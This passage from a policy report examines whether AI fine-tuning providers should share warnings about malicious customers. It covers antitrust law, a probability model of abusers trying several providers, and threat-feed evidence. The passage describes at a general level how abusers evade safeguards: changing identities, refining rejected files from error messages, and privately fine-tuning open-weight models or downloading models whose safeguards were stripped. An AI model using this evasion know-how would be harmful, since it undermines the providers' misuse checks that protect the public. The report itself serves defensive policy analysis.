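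*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The same distinction applies between a provider that bans a customer after its own investigation and a group of providers that agree to ban that customer. The suit also shows that private plaintiffs can act quickly, and federal guidance alone can't prevent them from suing.

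Officials have been sceptical as well. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging". The fear is that the leading companies would use safety to protect their position against newcomers. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) likewise calls the request a ruse.

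Antitrust experts' doubts are less political. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that technology could make a statute obsolete and said that agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

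Nearly all of this criticism concerns coordinated slowdowns. The Chamber asked its experts about firms slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, and such conduct comes close to an agreement to limit output. A provider that describes an encoded training file to its competitors isn't limiting anyone's output. The administration seems to distinguish the two, since in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, and it supports a long renewal of CISA 2015.

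The July bill protects both sharing information and delaying AI, which makes the two harder to separate. Critics of slowdowns have good reason to oppose the delay clause, and the sharing clause could fail with it. Congress could pass the sharing clause alone, and it would still cover what providers most need to tell each other about weapons and foreign states.

The critics are probably right, though, that sharing technique descriptions needs no exemption. The legal risk is already small, and a clear statement from the agencies, like the one in 2014, would reassure the cautious lawyers who have kept even the Forum's members from talking freely. The case for a statute is stronger for indicators, because a mistaken warning can harm a customer and lead to a private lawsuit. Nobody has made a convincing case for protecting joint refusals, since each provider can refuse a dangerous customer on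 its own.

### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can be enough to count as one. Companies can be exempt if they show that the restriction is necessary, that its benefits outweigh its harm, and that customers get a fair share of those benefits. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

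The most useful precedent is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register that told lenders about borrowers' debts and missed payments. The Court said such a register doesn't in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the lenders can't identify each other through it, and all of them can use it on equal terms.

An exchange for fine-tuning might struggle to meet two of those conditions, because a few cloud companies dominate the market and readers could often guess which provider had sent a warning from the model it described. Equal access is easier to arrange. An exchange that admitted small European fine-tuning firms on the same terms as Google and Microsoft would be in a stronger legal position than one open only to the largest developers. Each member would still have to decide for itself what to do about a reported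 customer.

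## How much sharing would reduce the harm

Nobody has measured how much sharing would reduce the harm from malicious fine-tuning, because no exchange for this kind of intelligence exists yet. A simple model can show which parts of an exchange matter most, and studies of shared cybersecurity data give some idea of how well those parts work in practice.

### Four providers and one persistent abuser

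Suppose an abuser tries four providers in turn and stops when one accepts the job. Each provider catches the job half the time, roughly the success rate of the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues. The checks are independent, so a job that gets past one provider is no more likely to get past the next.

Without sharing, the abuser fails only if all four providers catch the job. The chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so some provider accepts the job 94% of the time.

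Now suppose the first provider to catch the job warns the others, and each later provider recognises the abuser 80% of the time and refuses the job. A later provider accepts only if it fails to recognise the abuser (20%) and its own checks miss the job (50%). The chance of both is 10%, so each later provider blocks the job 90% of the time. The abuser fails if the first provider catches the job and the other three block it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%. The chance that some provider accepts therefore falls to 64%.

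If *d* is the chance that a provider's own checks catch the job and *r* is the chance that a warned provider recognises the abuser, the chance of acceptance is

1 − *d* × [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)]³

| Case | Chance that some provider accepts |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 94% |
| Sharing, 80% recognition | 64% |
| Sharing, 20% recognition because the abuser uses new identities | 89% |
| Sharing, 80% recognition, last provider not a member | 80% |
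| Sharing, perfect recognition | 50% |
| No sharing of bans, but each provider catches 80% of jobs | 59% |
| Each provider catches 80% of jobs, and sharing with 80% recognition | 29% |

Even if providers recognized every abuser banned elsewhere, half of all abusers would still succeed, because they succeed at the first provider they try, before anyone has a warning to send. Only better detection can stop them. This is a reason to share descriptions of techniques as well as account details, since a description can help a provider catch a customer nobody has banned before.

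Sharing loses most of its benefit when abusers take on new identities. If providers recognize only 20% of known abusers, sharing stops only about five more abusers in a hundred than no sharing. A scheme that mainly exchanged email and network addresses could easily have a recognition rate that low.

If one provider is left out of the sharing, more than half of the benefit is lost, whether the abuser tries that provider first or last. A warning that reaches the third and fourth providers but arrives too late for the second has the same effect, and the chance of acceptance is again 80%. The specialist firms outside the Frontier Model Forum therefore matter a good deal, even if each has few customers.

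Assuming that the providers' checks are independent probably overstates the benefit of sharing. If all four providers used the same detector, they would all catch a given job or all miss it, and half of abusers would succeed with or without warnings. Sharing also makes no difference for abusers who give up after one rejection, since half of them succeed either way.

On the other hand, rejected customers can learn from error messages and improve their files. If the catch rate falls from 50% at the first provider to 40%, 30% and 20% at the next three, 99% of abusers succeed without sharing. If sharing lets each later provider recognise 80% of the abusers already caught, 68% succeed. The benefit is about as large as before, because a better file doesn't help an abuser who is recognised.

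The model also counts any acceptance as a failure, although a provider may still catch the abuser once he starts using the tuned model. It does not account for honest customers whom a warning might wrongly affect.

### What studies of threat feeds found

Security companies and volunteers have long published threat feeds, which are lists of indicators such as network addresses and hashes of malware. Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of file hashes over almost eight months in 2017 and 2018. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weak computers, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those listed for trying to guess passwords and over 97% of those in the other categories.

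To see how much the feeds missed, the researchers used a network of 16 million mostly unused addresses, where nearly any incoming traffic is suspicious. In three months, they recorded about 20.7 million addresses scanning it. All the scanning feeds combined listed less than 2% of those addresses, and only around 10% of the larger scanners.

Expensive feeds overlapped just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators, depending on their type, appeared in both feeds.

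Low overlap partly supports sharing, because each company evidently knows things the others don't. But it is also a reason to doubt the 80% in the model. If two companies watching the same hackers rarely list the same address, a company using another's list will often fail to recognise an attacker.

Warnings also tend to arrive late. When both paid vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first, on average, though this comparison covered only a few dozen indicators. An abuser could try all four providers in a day or two.

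Newer evidence suggests that many indicators are out of date before customers receive them. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) matched two vendors' indicators against a year of traffic records from government networks. More than 98% of the indicators never appeared in the traffic. Of those that did, 81% appeared only before the vendor published them. Activity for one vendor's indicators peaked about 30 days before publication.

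The few indicators that the vendors tied to financially motivated criminals were last seen a median of 12 days before publication. The researchers suggest that criminals expect to be listed and replace their addresses in advance. This is close to the 20% case in the model, and it could happen without any abuser knowing which details providers exchange. By contrast, 92 newly registered web domains were last seen a median of 28 days after publication.

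Accuracy varies as well. Li, Dunn and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in some of the feeds, and automatically blocking them would have cut off ordinary users. Larger feeds were not consistently more or less accurate than smaller ones. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues analysed about six million STIX-format records from ten public sources. They found incorrect information in 19% of the records about threat actors, which is a poor precedent for sharing the names of fine-tuning customers. Only 0.09% of the indicator records included a rule that software could use to detect an attack.

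These figures are too pessimistic for some kinds of data that fine-tuning providers could share. Most of the feeds list network addresses and malware, which attackers can easily change, whereas a provider can also share a company number or bank card details. Fine-tuning providers also know more about their customers than security vendors know about anonymous hackers. Recognizing 80% of customers who reuse a card is therefore conceivable, but these studies provide no evidence for that rate with network addresses.

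Sharing seems to help most with attacks that existing defences don't yet recognise. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 members that published a free list of malicious web domains. An existing defence had acted against 58.4% of the domains before they appeared on the list, but against only 25.1% of those with a pandemic theme, which was a new kind of bait at the time.

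However, the coalition's vetting kept most of its members' discoveries off the list. It automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten security scanners flagged it as malicious, and just 5.14% of the domains users submitted through its main sharing platform passed. This kept false positives low but favoured familiar threats. Domains containing the word "whatsapp" eventually outnumbered those with a pandemic keyword. A fine-tuning exchange that accepted a technique only after several providers' detectors had flagged it would also favour familiar techniques. For new techniques, an investigator's evidence from a single provider is a better basis for acceptance.

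Peers can also report threats faster than vendors. In the 2020 comparison, a security manager at an oil and gas company said he often heard of threats from other companies in his sector before his paid suppliers reported them. That is only one person's experience, but it fits the case for direct contact between the people who investigate malicious fine-tuning at different providers.

### When members take more than they give

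Writing a warning costs a provider much more than receiving one. Suppose an investigator spends $6,000 worth of time preparing a case, and the warning saves three other providers $4,000 each. The total savings are $12,000, twice what the warning cost, but the provider that wrote it gets none of that money.

If all four providers prepare one case a year, each spends $6,000, saves $12,000 and comes out $6,000 ahead. A provider that stops contributing still saves $12,000 and spends nothing, so it does better by leaving the work to the others, which economists call free riding. If all four reason this way, nobody writes any warnings and nobody gains anything.

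*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, an economic analysis, found that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at lower cost, but that without suitable incentives firms hold back their own information and spend too little on security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* adds that a firm may keep an attack secret for fear of hurting its sales or share price. In a simulation, *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* found that free riding can make sharing more volatile and less beneficial early on, though other factors, such as cost savings, also matter. A new exchange for warnings about malicious fine-tuning would be most vulnerable to free riding at the start, when members have seen few useful warnings and have little reason to spend time writing their own.

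Actual sharing looks much like what the theory predicts. In the COVID-19 coalition, only 1% to 2% of members contributed indicators, and ten users made 90% of the contributions.

Commercial security firms also withhold threat intelligence. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a unique web address, so the researchers could trace who had passed it on. Two thirds of the vendors analysed the programs, but only 17% shared what they found. Antivirus companies generally received more intelligence than they shared, and each vendor shared less than half of its indicators.

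Sharing still led to action in many of these tests. Services that block dangerous web addresses often acted within a day, while the company that had registered the addresses took 8 to 11 days to suspend them. One antivirus company waited about two days before passing a program on, which delayed everyone who relied on that company to receive it.

An obvious remedy is to require every member to contribute. According to Bouwman and colleagues, established groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance often do this, but the requirement keeps out firms with little to offer. Among fine-tuning providers, those would probably be small firms that catch few abusers and have no investigators.

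The four-provider model supports keeping members that receive warnings but never send any. Such a member still blocks the abusers it recognises, and its silence does damage only when it is the first to catch someone. If an abuser is equally likely to try the silent member first, second, third or last, the abuser's chance of acceptance averages 68%, compared with 64% if everyone shares and 80% if the silent member is expelled.

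If no member shared anything, the figure would return to 94%, so the large providers need some obligation to contribute. That obligation could scale with the number of jobs a company runs. Small firms could contribute by reporting what happened after each match, which takes little effort.

### Tuning an open-weight model in private

Capable abusers can avoid every provider in the model by downloading an open-weight model, renting graphics cards by the hour and running the training themselves. The company that rents out the cards normally sees neither the training file nor the finished model, so it has nothing to screen or report.

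Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, point out that a developer cannot enforce limits on data or training against someone who holds the model's parameters. Any defence therefore has to be built into the model before release.

One proposed defence trains a model to answer harmful questions with good but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee in response to a question about killing someone. If an attacker later fine-tunes the model for malicious purposes, it becomes bad at everything. The defence worked in its designers' experiments, and ordinary fine-tuning did not cause the same damage. But it depends on developers choosing to use it, and it cannot protect copies of older models that people have already downloaded.

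Private tuning matters more because the best open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. Meserole's estimate of a four- to six-month US lead compares countries, but it is a reasonable guide to this gap because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

A fine-tuning service gives an abuser a smaller advantage than even that gap suggests, because the services mostly offer older closed models, such as GPT-4o, or limit newer ones to approved customers. A current open-weight model is a better starting point than GPT-4o. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the main exception, although Google designs its Flash models more for speed and low cost than for top performance.

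The argument that abusers need providers for access to the strongest models is fairly weak at the moment. It would become much stronger if a company let everyone fine-tune its best model, and shared warnings would be most valuable then.

Convenience and lack of skill are better reasons to expect some abusers to keep using providers. A fine-tuning service does the technical work, whereas someone working alone has to choose hardware, get the training software to run and keep a large model online afterwards. A fraudster who can write convincing emails may not know how to do any of this. But AI coding assistants make this work easier, and people can skip the training by downloading a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

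Nobody has published figures on how many abusers would switch to open-weight or locally run models. Some state-linked groups in AI companies' misuse reports already use such models, but these cases are weak evidence of what ordinary criminals would do.

The benefit of sharing depends on how many of the abusers whom every provider turns away go on to fine-tune privately. Suppose 40% do. In the model, 96 out of 100 abusers then get what they want without sharing and 78 with it, so sharing stops 18 people instead of the 30 it would stop if nobody switched. If 90% switch, it stops only three.

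Sharing may reduce harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of successful abusers, because the people most able to switch are probably also the most dangerous. It is therefore more likely to stop petty fraudsters and impulsive users than a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon. Stopping many small frauds could still justify an inexpensive exchange, but the weapons risk alone would be a weak reason for an expensive one.

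### What a scheme should measure

An exchange could replace most of the model's invented numbers with real data after a year or two, if its members record the right information from the start. Four metrics would cover most of what they need to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Matches confirmed | Matches in which the recipient found its own evidence of abuse | Abusers don't return, change their identities or use companies outside the scheme |
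| Time from first ban to next block | Hours between one provider's ban and another's refusal of the same abuser | Members send warnings slowly or leave them unread |
| Wrongful flags | Flags that a review or appeal found to be mistaken, as a number and as a share of all flags | Weak evidence, or details that many people share |
| Entries contributed by each member | Each member's share of all entries, and of the entries that led to a confirmed match elsewhere | Free riding, or dependence on one or two companies |

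Members should divide confirmed matches into those their own checks would have caught and those they would have missed. In the four-provider model, a warned provider recognises 80% of returning abusers, but it would have caught half of these without help. The warning therefore raises its blocking rate by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90%. To measure this gain, a provider could run its normal checks on a matched job before the reviewer reads the warning.

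The average time to the next block can be misleadingly short because it leaves out providers that never block the abuser. If one provider blocks him after two hours and three others never notice him, the average is two hours. The scheme should also count abusers whom a member accepted after a warning went out and discovered only later.

Counting every contribution would reward members for sending many entries that take little effort to collect, such as old network addresses. Counting only entries that led to a confirmed match at another provider would discourage this. Li, Dunn and colleagues also measure the share of each feed's entries that appear in no other feed. For fine-tuning, this measure would show which members supply information the others couldn't get elsewhere, although a unique entry can also be wrong.

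Staff time is also worth recording. In interviews for the 2020 comparison, 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. If reviewers at a fine-tuning firm spend 50 hours for each abuser they confirm, the firm will probably stop reading the warnings, regardless of the other figures.

Percentages can mislead when there are few cases. If eight of the first ten warned providers recognise a returning abuser, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The scheme should publish the counts behind each percentage and avoid ranking members on only a few cases.

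Real cases also leave out the abusers whom nobody catches. The exchange could fill part of that gap with planned tests, much as Galloway and colleagues did with their traceable programs. A tester would send one provider a harmless file that imitates a known attack, wait for the warning, and then try the other members with the same card, a new card and a reworded file. The exchange could then estimate the catch rate, the recognition rate and the delay directly.
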